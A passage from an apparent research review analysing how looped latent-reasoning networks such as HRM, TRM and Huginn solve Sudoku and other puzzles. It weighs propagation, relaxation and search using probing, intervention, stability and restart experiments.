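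The example also doesn't show how the improvement is spread over the run, because the first two boards come from steps 0 and 4. The 22 newly correct cells between them could have appeared in one step or over four. Sapunov gives no rule for choosing the puzzle or the steps. A failed puzzle with 60 blanks is shown next to it, and there the network had only 43 correct cells after 18 steps. Sapunov writes that the errors are concentrated in regions that require deep constraint propagation, but doesn't report a measure of that depth. Like Ren and Liu's single runs, these two puzzles are illustrations and can't show how often a pattern occurs.

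Even if the gradual improvement is typical, it wouldn't contradict the jumps in HRM, because the two networks' steps differ greatly in size. Sapunov's full run of 18 steps passes the puzzle through 18 layers, while a single HRM step passes it through 24. Layers in different networks may not do equal amounts of work, but a solution that forms over 18 layers could begin and end within one HRM step, and the decoded answers would show only the result.

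The two models are also trained differently. HRM uses deep supervision. Sapunov's network produces one answer per run from a weighted blend of the states at different steps, so its loss puts less pressure on each step to produce a complete solution.

Sapunov also calls two of the network's attention heads, the components that determine which cells read from which, "constraint propagators". The label is based on their attention patterns, which are structured around the puzzle's cells and hardly involve the memory tokens. But like a built-in constraint graph, these patterns show only where information can flow, so they are compatible with all three accounts.

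### From a jump to a guess

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM "guesses" the first fixed point it encounters, usually the one closest to its starting state. They think the steps on a plateau make no real progress and that the loop is a series of attempts to hit on a good state. As further evidence, they note that HRM solves more puzzles when it votes over relabelled copies, and they argue that the number of attempts would matter less to someone who reasoned a problem through.

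HRM always starts from the same latent state and has no randomness at test time, so nothing in a run corresponds to a random trial. In Ren and Liu's account, the state moves toward whichever attractor pulls more strongly. This is a form of relaxation rather than a guess in the sense of backtracking search, and it meets neither criterion for search.

A jump doesn't rule out propagation either. In the five-cell example, the other four cells stay unsettled until an XY-wing or some other means settles D, and then they follow in three rounds. A network that needed ten steps to settle D and could run three rounds within a step would show no progress for ten steps and then finish the puzzle in one. On a full board, a single elimination can set off a much longer cascade, and HRM has 24 layers per step to carry it out.

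The loss would show the same plateau. Suppose the network gives each of the two candidates in the five open cells a probability of one half, and gives the correct digit in every other cell a probability of one. Each open cell then contributes a loss of about 0.69, for a total of 3.5, or 0.04 per cell averaged over the board. The loss stays there while the deduction is missing and drops to zero when the cascade has finished. During the plateau, the decoder has to print one of the two digits in each open cell, so the grid would contain errors and probably conflicts.

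The network's confidence should help distinguish a stalled deduction from a false attractor. In a stalled deduction, the network should be uncertain about the open cells and right about the rest, while at a false attractor it could be confident in wrong digits. Ren and Liu's loss curves can't separate the two, because a low plateau in the total loss could come from many uncertain cells or from a few confident mistakes.

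The decoded digits may also hide progress, because they show only the highest-scoring digit in each cell. Krishna and colleagues examined the other scores, using a separately trained attention version of TRM that solved 531 of the 1,000 puzzles in 16 steps. They kept the network's k highest-scoring digits for each blank cell, and a conventional program then searched these candidates for a legal grid. The number of solved puzzles barely changed with k = 2 or 3, but rose to 754 with k = 4. So in 223 of the 469 failures, the correct digit for every blank cell was among the network's top four.

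This shows that a wrong grid can hide useful information, but it is weak evidence of progress during a plateau. The conventional program did the searching, and such programs can solve these puzzles from the clues alone. A network that had only eliminated the digits ruled out by the clues might also have often ranked the correct digit in the top four. The small gain at k = 2 and 3 also suggests that most failed boards weren't close to a solution, in the sense of having the correct digit ranked just behind the top choice in every wrong cell. The test also covers only one step, so it can't show whether the correct digits climb the ranking during the steps before the jump, as they should if the network makes hidden progress.

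Rodrigues and Kang trained simple classifiers to predict from HRM's latent state whether the digit in a cell is right. At the last step, classifiers reading the slow state were correct for 82.5% of cells, but HRM gets roughly 80% of cells right, so always predicting "right" would be nearly as accurate. Other classifiers detected with about 88% accuracy whether a digit was repeated in its row, column or box. HRM doesn't seem to depend on the directions these classifiers use, since removing them affected its answers about as little as removing random directions.

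Search could also produce a jump, if it replaced the last wrong assumption with the right one and the remaining digits followed. In that case, the changes that Krishna and colleagues saw in the decoded grid before the solving step might be failed trials. But a digit can also change because the evidence for it changes, as happened for cell C under belief propagation.

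## Does the latent state hold rival candidates and retract them?

Wang and colleagues made the original claim for search when they introduced HRM. They decoded grids from the middle of its runs and thought the Sudoku grids resembled depth-first search, which follows one line of guesses to a dead end and then returns to the last choice. On mazes, HRM appeared to explore several routes at once, drop the blocked or inefficient ones, and then refine a rough outline of the answer. On ARC, it made small improvements to the grid, which they compared to hill climbing. Their reading therefore combines search on Sudoku with something closer to relaxation on ARC. They presented it as a first look and left a definitive answer to later work.

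### What the decoded boards show

In the Sudoku pictures, red cells break a rule and grey cells have changed since the previous picture. A grey cell shows only that a different digit now has the highest score, which also happened to cell C under belief propagation without any guess. So although digits appear, conflict and are replaced, as they might in a search that displayed its trials, these changes alone don't show that the model is guessing.

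A depth-first search would leave a more specific pattern. A failed guess would disappear together with its consequences, and it wouldn't return to its cell until some earlier guess had changed. Wang and colleagues don't report how often HRM's boards follow this pattern. Deep supervision also trains HRM to give a full answer at every step, so its boards contain digits even in cells it hasn't settled. Some of the red and grey may come from those cells.

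The way Wang and colleagues obtained the boards adds a further doubt. HRM normally produces an answer only at the end of a step. To get a board after every update of the fast state, they ran the slow module an extra time on the current pair of states, which HRM's own run doesn't do, and decoded the result. Each board therefore shows what HRM would answer if the slow module ran at that point, which may differ from what either state contains.

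Decoding at an unusual point can produce nonsense. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, decoded TRM's scratch memory on a Sudoku after its first six updates and got a 5 in all 81 cells. TRM's decoder is trained only on the answer state, so this board is no evidence that TRM held 5 as a candidate in any cell. Wang and colleagues' extra pass probably makes their boards more meaningful, but nobody has checked by how much.

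The maze pictures come closer to showing several alternatives at once. However, HRM's decoder labels each maze cell separately, so a picture with many branches may mean only that many cells have a fair chance of lying on the route, even if the network has not followed any branch to its end. That would be like listing two candidates in a Sudoku cell.

### A language model that changes its answer

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from a different kind of network, Huginn-0125, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Huginn passes text through two entry layers, repeats a block of four layers many times, then predicts the next word with two exit layers. The number of repetitions varied randomly during training, so the exit layers learned to decode the state after any of them. The probabilities that Cui and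 Ye decoded at each step are therefore the ones Huginn would give if it stopped there, which avoids the problem with HRM's pictures.

They wrote 260 questions with four answer options each and ran Huginn for 30 steps on each question under 25 different orders of the options. A run counts as backtracking if one option leads for at least three steps in a row, a different option later leads for at least three, and that later option is the final answer. For example, when asked what starfish are classified as, given that they aren't fish, Huginn first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm".

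By this definition, 32% of runs on the standard questions backtracked. Cui and Ye report that these runs were 34% more accurate than the others, and that 52% of the switches ended on the right answer. The 34% seems more likely to be a relative gain than a difference in percentage points. A backtracking run ends on the option it switched to, so about 52% of those runs should be right. A relative gain of 34% would then mean the other runs were right about 39% of the time, while a gap of 34 percentage points would mean 18%, which is worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

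Cui and Ye's comparison can't establish their claim that Huginn is more accurate because it revises its answers, since the questions where it changes its answer are different from those where it doesn't. Huginn may change its answer mainly on questions where it has learned the relevant facts but one wrong option is plausible, which would explain its higher accuracy on them.

In Cui and Ye's breakdown of the abandoned answers, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question in 72% of switches, the second closest in 22% and the least close in 6%. These shares add up to 100%, so the breakdown contains no switches away from the right answer. Either Huginn never made one, or Cui and Ye left them out. To tell whether switching helps overall, we would need to know how many right answers it loses. Cui and Ye also compare the 72% with a chance rate of 25%, but a random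 choice among three wrong options would give 33%. The 72% is still well above that.

Cui and Ye also varied the difficulty. They defined exploration as the time until the probabilities barely changed for three steps in a row. It lasted 54% longer on the standard questions than on easier versions whose wrong options were obviously unrelated. (Their abstract says exploration was 54% shorter on the easier versions, but 54% longer on the standard questions means 35% shorter on the easier ones.) When they replaced the right option with another wrong one, the probabilities stayed spread out for all 30 steps.

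They conclude that Huginn searches, but simply weighing evidence would give the same results. Each step might add some evidence for each option, with word associations contributing early and factual knowledge later. The option most closely related to the question would then take the lead, and the right one would sometimes overtake it. Unrelated options would fall behind sooner, and without a right option, none would gain a clear lead. The network would never have to assume an answer, work out what follows and find a contradiction.

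A Sudoku also differs from a multiple-choice question because the question lists the alternatives, while a Sudoku solver has to construct them from dozens of interdependent cells. Nothing else in the question depends on the chosen option, so the network can switch options without revising anything else. Cui and Ye's definition would count even the change at cell C under belief propagation as backtracking if 4 had led for three rounds instead of one. Their result does show that a looped network can switch from a stable wrong answer to the right one without outside help. They limit their findings to one model and one synthetic set of four-choice questions.

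### Erasing and swapping HRM's states

Decoded answers show what a state contains but not how the network uses it, so Rodrigues and Kang changed HRM's states during its runs and compared the final answers with those of undisturbed runs. They erased a state by setting it to zero, froze it by blocking further updates, moved it to a different time within the same run, or replaced it with the state from another puzzle. The table shows the resulting changes in percentage points. Undisturbed runs got about 80% of Sudoku cells right and produced a valid route in 92% to 94% of mazes.

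| Intervention | Sudoku cells right | Valid maze routes |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the slow state at every step | −19.3 | −32.5 |
| Erase the fast state at every step | −19.3 | −8.5 |
| Erase the slow state at the last step only | −26.0 | −38.5 |
| Erase the fast state at any one step | −1.0 at most | −4.5 at most |
| Freeze the slow state after the first step | −9.1 | Little change |
| Use another puzzle's slow state at the last step | −66.7 | −26 |
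| Use another puzzle's fast state at the last step | −0.1 | −43 to −56 |

On Sudoku, the slow state carries the answer. Freezing the fast state at any point made almost no difference, and neither did replacing it with the fast state from another puzzle at the last step. A search has to keep a record of the alternatives it has yet to try. These results make it unlikely that HRM keeps such a record in the fast state from one step to the next, although it could keep one in the slow state. On mazes, the fast state carries the unfinished route, and the slow state matters mostly at the end, when HRM produces its answer.

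Rodrigues and Kang infer from the timing of the losses that the slow state gradually accumulates the solution. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 6.8 points at the first Sudoku step and 26.0 at the last. But a late erasure also leaves HRM fewer steps to rebuild what it lost, so the drop would probably grow toward the end even if the state contained equally useful information throughout. The freezing results avoid this problem. Blocking updates after the first step lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, while blocking them from the middle of the run lowered it very little, so most of the improvement in cell accuracy comes early.

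They also moved slow states between steps, numbered 0 to 15. Moving the state from step 9, 12 or 15 into step 2 raised cell accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points, and moving the state from step 10 into steps 13 to 15 lowered it by 0.2 to 0.6. They say this confirms that HRM refines its answer monotonically. However, HRM uses the same weights and receives the same clues at every step, and its input doesn't include the step number. Moving a state from step 15 to step 2 is therefore nearly the same as running HRM for 13 extra steps, and moving one from step 10 to step 13 is like stopping three steps early. The experiment confirms that longer runs get slightly more cells right on average, which would also be true of a search that solved more puzzles over time.

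We learn more about retraction from the swaps between puzzles. When Rodrigues and Kang inserted another Sudoku's slow state at the last step, the share of correct cells fell from 78.3% to 11.6%, about what random digits would achieve. This is unsurprising, since HRM had no time left to respond. But inserting it at step 4, with about eleven steps to go, still lowered the share by 60.6 points, to 17.7%. HRM received the correct clues throughout those steps, yet its output followed the other puzzle and even overwrote some of the clues.

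A solver that checked its digits against the clues would have discarded most of the foreign digits and started again. HRM apparently doesn't do this, although it recovers better when the state is missing. In mazes, HRM was also much better at rebuilding missing information than at rejecting false information. Erasing the fast state at a single step lowered performance by at most 4.5 points, while inserting the fast state from another maze lowered it by 43 to 56.

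This is the best evidence so far against a general retraction mechanism in HRM, but it is limited because HRM never encounters a state from a different puzzle during training. HRM might still retract a wrong digit that it produced itself, in a state that otherwise fits the clues.

### Conflicts that HRM encodes but may not use

A solver has to detect that something is wrong before it can retract a digit. Rodrigues and Kang found such information in HRM's state by using linear probes, classifiers that read a property from a weighted sum of the state's numbers. Their probes for repeated digits rose in accuracy from about 74% at the first step to about 88% at the last. The probes for rows, columns and boxes used almost the same direction in the state, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means identical directions, so HRM seems to encode conflict in general, whichever rule is broken.

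To test whether HRM uses this information, Rodrigues and Kang removed each probe's direction w, scaled to length one, from the state z:

z ← z − (zᵀw)w

On Sudoku and mazes, this changed the answers no more than removing a random direction did. Similar probes also worked on ARC, mostly with 80% to 98% accuracy, but Rodrigues and Kang drew no causal conclusions from those.

The null result is weaker than it looks. Each cell's state has 512 dimensions, and the procedure removes one at a time. When Rodrigues and Kang retrained the same Sudoku probe with different random seeds, its directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.71, although its accuracy hardly varied. The same information is therefore readable along several directions, so removing one may leave much of it in the others. The probes also covered only digits, clues, correctness and conflicts. None was for a runner-up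 digit or one that HRM had already rejected, so the results don't show whether the state holds rival candidates.

Rodrigues and Kang then tried a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each state using a few active features out of many. They encoded HRM's state, set 50 of the features to zero, decoded the result and continued the run. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku cell accuracy by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. On mazes, the rate of valid routes fell by 3.0 and 3.4 points, respectively. They infer that HRM's computation is spread across the whole state instead of depending on a small set of features.

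The loss may instead come mostly from the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the state, which affects both conditions equally. Of the 2,048 features in a Sudoku autoencoder, 704 never activated and another 1,095 activated less than 0.1% of the time. A random set of 50 would contain only about six features that activate more often, and zeroing an inactive feature changes nothing. Copying errors might also explain why removing 32 features caused a loss of about 12 points in both conditions, three times as much as removing 50. Passing the state through the autoencoder without removing anything would show how much of the loss the copying causes.

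In one case, removing the 16 most active features lowered the score more than removing 16 random ones (3.1 points versus 2.1). Rodrigues and Kang also trained an HRM with gradients through all the updates within a step, in case HRM's shortcut had prevented clearer features from forming. Removing 50 features from this version lowered the score by 29.6 points whether they chose the most active ones or random ones, which also fits either explanation.

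They also looked for features that track naked or hidden singles, since a network that had learned these rules might well contain such features. The 14 best-matching features corresponded to clues, correct digits or conflicts within a box, and no correlation exceeded 0.41. This approach therefore found no more evidence of explicit propagation rules than of search.

Rodrigues and Kang conclude that HRM performs "constraint-aware iterative refinement" on a puzzle-specific state. The swaps are good evidence that the state is puzzle-specific. The probes show that it contains information about constraints, but the removals don't show that HRM uses that information. "Refinement" describes the average improvement over a run, which message passing and relaxation would both produce. Their conclusion describes HRM's behaviour reasonably well, but it doesn't identify the procedure behind it.

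### How far a disturbance spreads

When a solver retracts a digit, the change has to reach the cells that depended on it. Miyanishi and Morimura measured how far a change to one cell travels in HRM and TRM. They added random noise to the vector of one cell v and recorded A(u,v), the resulting change in the vector of every cell u. Their locality score is the share of the total change that stays in a neighbourhood N(v):

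L(v) = Σ over u in N(v) of A(u,v) / Σ over all u of A(u,v)

For Sudoku, Miyanishi and Morimura used the 3 × 3 box around the cell as the neighbourhood. A box contains 9 of the 81 cells, so a disturbance that spread evenly would score 0.111. The score was 0.374 for HRM's slow state and 0.193 for TRM's answer state. On mazes and ARC, changes to these states also stayed local more often than expected by chance. Miyanishi and Morimura say that each update writes information locally and repeated updates build it into a larger structure, which sounds much like message passing.

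On Sudoku, however, the box includes the disturbed cell, which would change a lot anyway. If 30% of the change stayed in that cell and the rest spread evenly over the other 80, the score would be 0.37, almost the same as HRM's. A high score therefore needn't mean that the disturbance spreads according to the rules of Sudoku.

A second analysis avoids this problem by leaving out the disturbed cell. Of all pairs of cells, 10% share a box, another 7.5% share only a row, 7.5% share only a column, and 75% share none. In both models, the effects of the noise divided among these groups in roughly the same proportions, so they didn't favour cells linked by a rule. But when Miyanishi and Morimura calculated the effect of an infinitesimal change to HRM's fast state, about 25% of it fell on cells in the same column, more than three times the chance level.

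Neither result is strong evidence for or against propagation. Any two cells are at most two hops apart and each HRM module has four layers, so a disturbance can reach the whole board in a single update. The noise results also show no sign of selective retraction, but random noise is a poor test of it because it corrupts everything a cell's vector encodes. A retraction would replace one digit and leave unrelated information intact.

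### Backtracking over TRM's candidate digits

Krishna and colleagues let a conventional backtracking program search among TRM's k highest-scoring digits for each blank cell. The program could visit up to 200,000 positions per puzzle. This test also bears on whether the latent state holds rival candidates.

| Digits allowed per blank cell (k) | Puzzles solved, of 1,000 | Positions visited, 95th percentile |
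|---|---|---|
| 1 | 531 | 59 |
| 2 | 533 | 59 |
| 3 | 537 | 659 |
| 4 | 754 | 9,304 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 16,049 |

For every k, the number of puzzles the program solved equaled the number whose lists included the right digit for every blank cell. The program never failed for lack of time, so the added successes measure the information in TRM's scores.

The 223 puzzles that the program recovered with k = 4 are what we would expect if TRM scores each cell's digits separately but hasn't made the choices agree across cells. Belief propagation on the five-cell example shows how this can happen. After one round, the most likely digit is 4 for both C and D, although they share a row. Taking the top digit in each cell gives an illegal board, but a program that can choose between each cell's top two digits finds the solution.

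Krishna and colleagues note that all 469 failed boards are complete and break the rules. This does not support the same interpretation, because when a puzzle has only one solution, every complete wrong answer breaks a rule or contradicts a clue, however the network arrived at it.

In the last row of the table, k = 9, so TRM's scores exclude no digits, and the program solves all 1,000 puzzles. Restricting the program to TRM's top four digits made it fail on 246 of them and saved relatively little work, so the 223 recoveries don't show that TRM was close to solving those puzzles. Krishna and colleagues also chose k = 4 using the same 1,000 puzzles, so on new puzzles the large jump might not come between k = 3 and k = 4.

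The rows for small k are more informative about rivals. Suppose a failed run ended with two complete hypotheses in its state, the right solution and one wrong alternative, and both influenced the scores. Each blank cell's top two digits would then come from these hypotheses, and the program would find the solution with k = 2. It did so in only 2 of the 469 failures. If there were two wrong alternatives, k = 3 would be enough, but the program recovered only 6 with k = 3. So at the end of a failed run, TRM's scores almost never look like a choice between the right solution and one or two complete rivals. The other 217 recoveries could involve three rivals each, but uncertainty within individual cells explains them more simply.

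## Why do longer runs and fresh starts solve more puzzles?

A TRM run that is still wrong after 16 steps may have failed, or it may not have finished. To find out which, Krishna and colleagues let trained TRMs continue to 512 steps with the same weights. They used 1,000 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme's test set, all from a list of especially hard Sudokus that members of a players' forum collected.

| Model | Solved by step 16 (%) | Solved by step 512 (%) | Failures at step 16 that it solved later |
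|---|---|---|---|
| Attention TRM | 59.2 | 87.5 | 283 of 408 |
| TRM-MLP | 74.4 | 91.9 | 175 of 256 |
| Second attention TRM | 52.1 | 72.6 | 206 of 479 |

In the first two models, more than two thirds of the apparent failures were unfinished runs. The attention model reached its late solutions at a median of step 62, and TRM-MLP at a median of step 43. TRM-MLP kept every solution it found, while the attention model temporarily lost 16 of its 875 but had recovered them all by step 512. The second attention model, which has the same architecture as the first but comes from a separate training run, later solved only 43% of its failures, so the share of failures that are unfinished runs depends a lot on the trained weights.

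At step 16, runs that would solve their puzzle later looked like runs that never would. In the attention model, the scratch memory was still changing by 76% of its size per step on puzzles the model solved later, compared with 2.5% on puzzles it had already solved. In the runs that solved late, the memory settled only once the model had solved the puzzle.

The unsolved puzzles don't have higher difficulty ratings, which count how many times *tdoku* backtracks. For the attention model, the median rating was 27 for puzzles solved within 16 steps, 24 for those solved later and 20 for those never solved. Among the solved puzzles, those with higher ratings tended to be solved slightly earlier (a rank correlation of −0.10). *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for another kind of looped network, in which each cell repeatedly updates from its surroundings.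 That network did worst on puzzles that need 6 to 16 backtracks, and better on those that need 54 to 290.

If each step tried a candidate the way *tdoku* does, puzzles with more backtracks should take longer. No such trend appeared, even though the ratings in Krishna and colleagues' set range widely, from 2 to 140. This is good evidence against a search like *tdoku*'s, but weaker evidence against search in general, because a solver with different deduction rules would have to guess on different puzzles. It is also consistent with the strong correlation between solving time and chain depth in Salvatori and Forasassi's network, because chain depth doesn't count wrong guesses and their boards were much easier.

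### Stable along the path, unstable elsewhere

A solved state stays solved for hundreds of steps, so we might expect every small disturbance of it to die out. Krishna and colleagues found that this isn't so. They used the derivative J of a whole step, which gives the effect of a tiny change in the current state on the next one. If d is the direction in which the state is about to move, scaled to length one, then

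γ = ‖Jd‖ and σ = the largest ‖Jv‖ over all directions v of length one

One step multiplies a tiny displacement along the path by γ, and a tiny displacement in the most sensitive direction by σ. Values below one mean that the displacement shrinks. The table gives the medians for the attention model.

| Puzzles | γ at step 16 | γ at step 512 | σ at step 16 | σ at step 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by step 16 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 26 | 27 |
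| Solved later | 2.28 | 0.31 | 392 | 27 |
| Never solved | 3.44 | 2.09 | 529 | 317 |

After the model reaches a solution, its state contracts along its own path but still expands 27-fold in some other direction. The expansion factor σ was above one at every state tested, in both architectures.

In the attention model, a solved state persists because small changes to it don't keep growing. A nudge in the most sensitive direction grew about 24-fold in one step, but that step also turned it into a direction that the next step hardly amplifies, and after 16 steps it had shrunk to a tenth of its original size. The results were less consistent for TRM-MLP, where the nudge grew 6.6-fold at first and was still about 1.9 times its original size after 16 steps, with an uncertainty range that includes shrinkage.

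Unfinished runs are more sensitive to small disturbances than finished runs, which usually absorb them. When an unfinished run's state was changed by one ten-thousandth of its size, even in a random direction, the distance between the changed and unchanged runs grew to about the size of the state itself within 16 steps. This difference makes fresh starts and added noise useful, because they can move an unsolved run to a different state without dislodging a solved one.

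Krishna and colleagues found that motion before a solution is roughly constant, although values of γ above one might suggest that successive moves grow. If the moves doubled in size each time, the state would soon explode. The derivative describes tiny displacements, and the moves in an unfinished run are far too large for it to predict their length.

The contraction after a solution fits all three accounts. The growth before it is more informative, since a state sliding smoothly down a fixed energy wouldn't stay this sensitive for hundreds of steps. Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai's continuous-time solver does stay sensitive, because it keeps changing the energy while it runs.

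### The start changes the solving time

*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) studies networks that iterate toward a steady state. Such a network is path independent if it tends to reach the same steady behaviour from any starting state, given enough computation. More path-independent networks did better on problems harder than those in their training, which need more iterations. The link is more than a correlation, because changes that promoted path independence improved these results and changes that penalised it made them worse.

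Exact constraint propagation is path independent, because sound deductions lead to the same candidate lists in any order. A complete backtracking search also reaches the same answer from any starting state if the puzzle has one solution, so solving time distinguishes the two methods better than the final answer does. The number of rounds of sound deductions depends on the clues, so an arbitrary starting state should barely affect it.

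Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, measured how a trained network's starting point affects the time it takes to settle on an answer. They started the network from a 200 × 200 grid of points on a random plane through its latent space and counted the steps until the decoded answer stopped changing. On hard Sudokus, neighbouring starting points could take very different numbers of steps, and zooming in on the boundaries between fast and slow regions revealed more structure of the same kind. They found similar patterns in several architectures and on mazes, ARC tasks and arithmetic puzzles.

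They attribute this to transient chaos, in which a system behaves chaotically for a while and then settles. In their explanation, a run passes near saddles, states that attract it from most directions and repel it along a few. Two runs that arrive almost together can leave along different routes, one of them much longer. When they decoded a Sudoku state near a saddle, the grid was nearly correct but had repeated digits.

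This is evidence against exact propagation on hard puzzles, but weaker evidence against message passing in general, because belief propagation on a graph with many loops can also be sensitive to its starting values. A search could be sensitive too, if tiny differences decided which of two nearly equal candidates it tried first.

Some of Lai and colleagues' broader claims need qualifying. They report that the variation in times grows with difficulty, but they measure difficulty by the average number of steps, and times can't vary much on a puzzle that takes two or three steps from every start. They also excluded planes from these statistics if fewer than 90% of the starts reached the model's final answer or more than 1% ran out of steps. On the remaining planes, the answer is nearly path independent, and runs differ mainly in how long they take. Results from these planes can explain why a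 run is slow, but not why some runs settle permanently on a wrong answer.

Lai and colleagues also trained a small looped Transformer to solve systems of eight equations in eight unknowns, modulo 3. Early in training, many wrong answers were stable fixed points, and runs settled at the nearest one. After about 150,000 training steps, these points lost their stability and became saddles, and runs began to reach the right answer. If some of the rival attractors in HRM are really saddles, a longer run would escape them too.

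In the trained network, small differences grew only in the unknowns that require several steps of elimination and died out in those that simple substitution solves. Lai and colleagues compare the first group to the core of a puzzle, the part left over when constraint propagation stops. The instability therefore occurs where a solver would need more than simple propagation. The solver wouldn't have to guess, though, since Gaussian elimination solves such systems without guessing.

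### Training from random starts

Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, try to make the right answer easier to reach from anywhere. Their model, EqR, is a TRM-style network that starts each training run from a random latent state and adds a little noise to each update:

z ← z + (1 − λ)(f(z, x) − z) + βε

Here f is the network's update, ε is random noise, β = 0.01 sets the noise strength, and λ = 0.05 shortens each move slightly. Training from random starts penalises the network for giving different answers to the same puzzle, which encourages path independence.

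On Sudoku-Extreme, these changes alone raised the score at 16 steps only from 84.8% to 86.4%. Running EqR for 64 steps raised it to 93.0%, and 128 runs of 64 steps from different starts raised it to 99.8%. On a test set called Sudoku-Lite, a single run went from 84.3% at 16 steps to 96.1% at 1,024. Using eight times as much computation, 128 runs of 64 steps reached 97.9%, so one long run gave this network most of the gain.

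EqR chooses among its runs by the residual ‖f(z, x) − z‖, the distance that the next update would move the state. It returns the answer from the run with the smallest residual over the last few iterations. This works for EqR but not reliably for an ordinary TRM. Huang and colleagues found that choosing the TRM run with the smallest residual can do worse than a majority vote, because some runs settle on wrong answers. Most of Krishna and colleagues' unsolved runs, by contrast, were still changing.

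Huang and colleagues use this picture to predict when more steps or restarts will help. If no attractor decodes to the right answer, neither helps. If right and wrong attractors coexist, or the right one has a narrow basin, restarts help most. If the right one has a broad basin, more steps are enough. Restarts made little difference, however, until each run had about four steps.

They write that "inference acts as an adaptive search", meaning that more computation drives the state toward favourable attractors. Within a single run, this report would call that relaxation. The state doesn't hold two hypotheses to compare, and the experiments don't show it undoing a commitment along with everything that followed from it. "Search" better describes the 128 runs, because there a program compares the results and keeps one.

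*Equilibrium Reasoners* also tests a deep network without shared weights, which provides most of the control that earlier comparisons lacked. A stack of 42 separate blocks solved 2.6% of Sudoku-Extreme, while two blocks applied 21 times each solved 32.6%. Both fitted their training puzzles about equally well (94%), so repetition helped the network generalise. Longer runs with a loss and a weight update after every segment then raised the score to 74.7%. This part of the gain comes from training a loop, regardless of what the loop computes.

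### Many runs and one answer

Restarts can work on a network that wasn't trained for them. Of the 42 points that Ren and Liu added to HRM's score, 37 came from voting over relabelled puzzles and saved versions of the network, and about 5 came from the easier training puzzles.

The gain from relabelling is evidence against clean propagation, in which the network applies the rules to all digits alike. Such a network would solve either every relabelled copy of a puzzle or none of them, so voting would not help. The gain is compatible with a search that tries low digits first, which would take different times on different copies, and with a relaxation with uneven learned weights, which would take different paths. Disagreements between the saved versions are not evidence about the number of basins in any one of them, because each version is a different network.

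*Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* (Efstathiou and Balwani, 2026) describes TRM's recursion as a search through a landscape of attractors. According to Sghaier and colleagues, Efstathiou and Balwani added noise only to the initial hidden state, on a subset of Sudoku-Extreme. *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning* (Corbett, Sood and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that correct solutions lie within reach of the path TRM takes without noise. But a solution near that path doesn't mean that TRM is searching for it when no noise is added.

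Sghaier and colleagues' Probabilistic TRM adds noise at every step and uses the halting head to choose among 100 runs. At least one run was correct on 99.06% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, and the head's choice was correct on 98.75%, so the head rarely missed a correct solution when the runs had found one. On Sudoku, an ordinary program could also pick out a correct solution by checking the rows, columns and boxes.

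Corbett and colleagues use the head's scores during the run as well. They start 16 noisy copies with equal weights w, and after each update of the answer they set

w ← w · p^β

where p is the head's estimate of the probability that the copy's current answer is right, and β controls how strongly it counts. They then rescale the weights to add up to one. When a few copies hold most of the weight, the program duplicates them and drops the others, and at the end it returns the answer of the copy with the highest weight. Each copy makes 336 network calls, as many as an ordinary 16-step TRM run.

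| Method | What varies between runs | What picks the answer | One run (%) | Many runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and Liu | Digit labels and saved weights | Vote | 59.9 | 96.9 |
| *Generative Recursive Reasoning* | Random updates, also used in training | Majority vote of 20 runs | 86.6 | 96.1 |
| Corbett and colleagues | Noise at every update | Halting head's scores along 16 runs | 85.9 | 98.0 |
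| Sghaier and colleagues | Noise at every step | Halting head's final score in 100 runs | 87.3 | 98.75 |
| Huang and colleagues | Random starting state | Smallest final residual in 128 runs | 93.0 | 99.8 |

The rows can't be ranked fairly because the networks and the amounts of computation differ. For example, Sghaier and colleagues used 64 steps for each of their 100 runs but only 16 for their single run.

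Noise doesn't make a single run better, but it changes which puzzles the run solves, and the improvement comes from choosing among runs. In Corbett and colleagues' tests, a single noisy run solved 84.3% of puzzles, slightly fewer than the 85.9% solved without noise. Yet it solved 35.7% of the puzzles on which the noise-free run had failed. Those puzzles are about 5% of the total, so TRM must have solved nearly 7% of the total only without noise.

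A single run solved only 35.7% of those failed puzzles, but a vote among 16 noisy runs solved 79.5%. If the wrong runs on a typical puzzle had all ended at the same wrong grid, they would have outvoted the right ones, so they must usually disagree with each other. This disagreement is easier to explain if runs can stop at many different wrong grids, or are still changing when they end, than if one wrong grid attracts most of them.

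### What the halting head can recognise

Dropping unpromising copies early did not help, as it would have if the halting head could detect that an unfinished run was getting closer to a solution. Choosing by the final score alone solved 98.1% of the test puzzles and 88.4% of the earlier failures, while Corbett and colleagues' method of duplicating and dropping copies during the run solved 98.0% and 85.9%. Their method may have discarded some copies that would have succeeded later, but the difference is small and the two evaluations used different numbers of random seeds.

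Tracking the scores along each run had one clear benefit when the head was deliberately corrupted with strong noise. Choosing by the final score then solved only 65.3% of the earlier failures. Adding up the scores along each run, without dropping any copies, still solved 83.9%, because the errors partly cancelled out.

Sghaier and colleagues' example runs suggest why early selection adds so little. When a run succeeds late, the head's score stays negative while the run is stuck and rises at the same step as the share of correct cells. They also found that pushing the latent state in the direction that would raise the score worked no better than adding noise of the same size, although the plots had suggested that this direction led toward good answers.

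So the head detects a solution once it is there but does little to predict one beforehand. A search needs a better signal to choose which unfinished line to pursue. The latent state might contain one that the head doesn't use, since the head was trained only to classify the current answer as right or wrong.

### One long run or many short ones?

For the same amount of computation, we can run a network once for 1,600 steps or 100 times for 16 steps each. If every step had the same chance of finding the solution, both approaches should solve about the same number of puzzles. Sghaier and colleagues compared them on 313 puzzles of five types from Pencil Puzzle Bench, a collection of logic puzzles. One ordinary 16-step run solved 81.2%, the 1,600-step run solved 83.4%, and the 100 short runs solved 94.6%. On the Sudokus among them, the figures were 62.9%, 74.2% and 96.9%.

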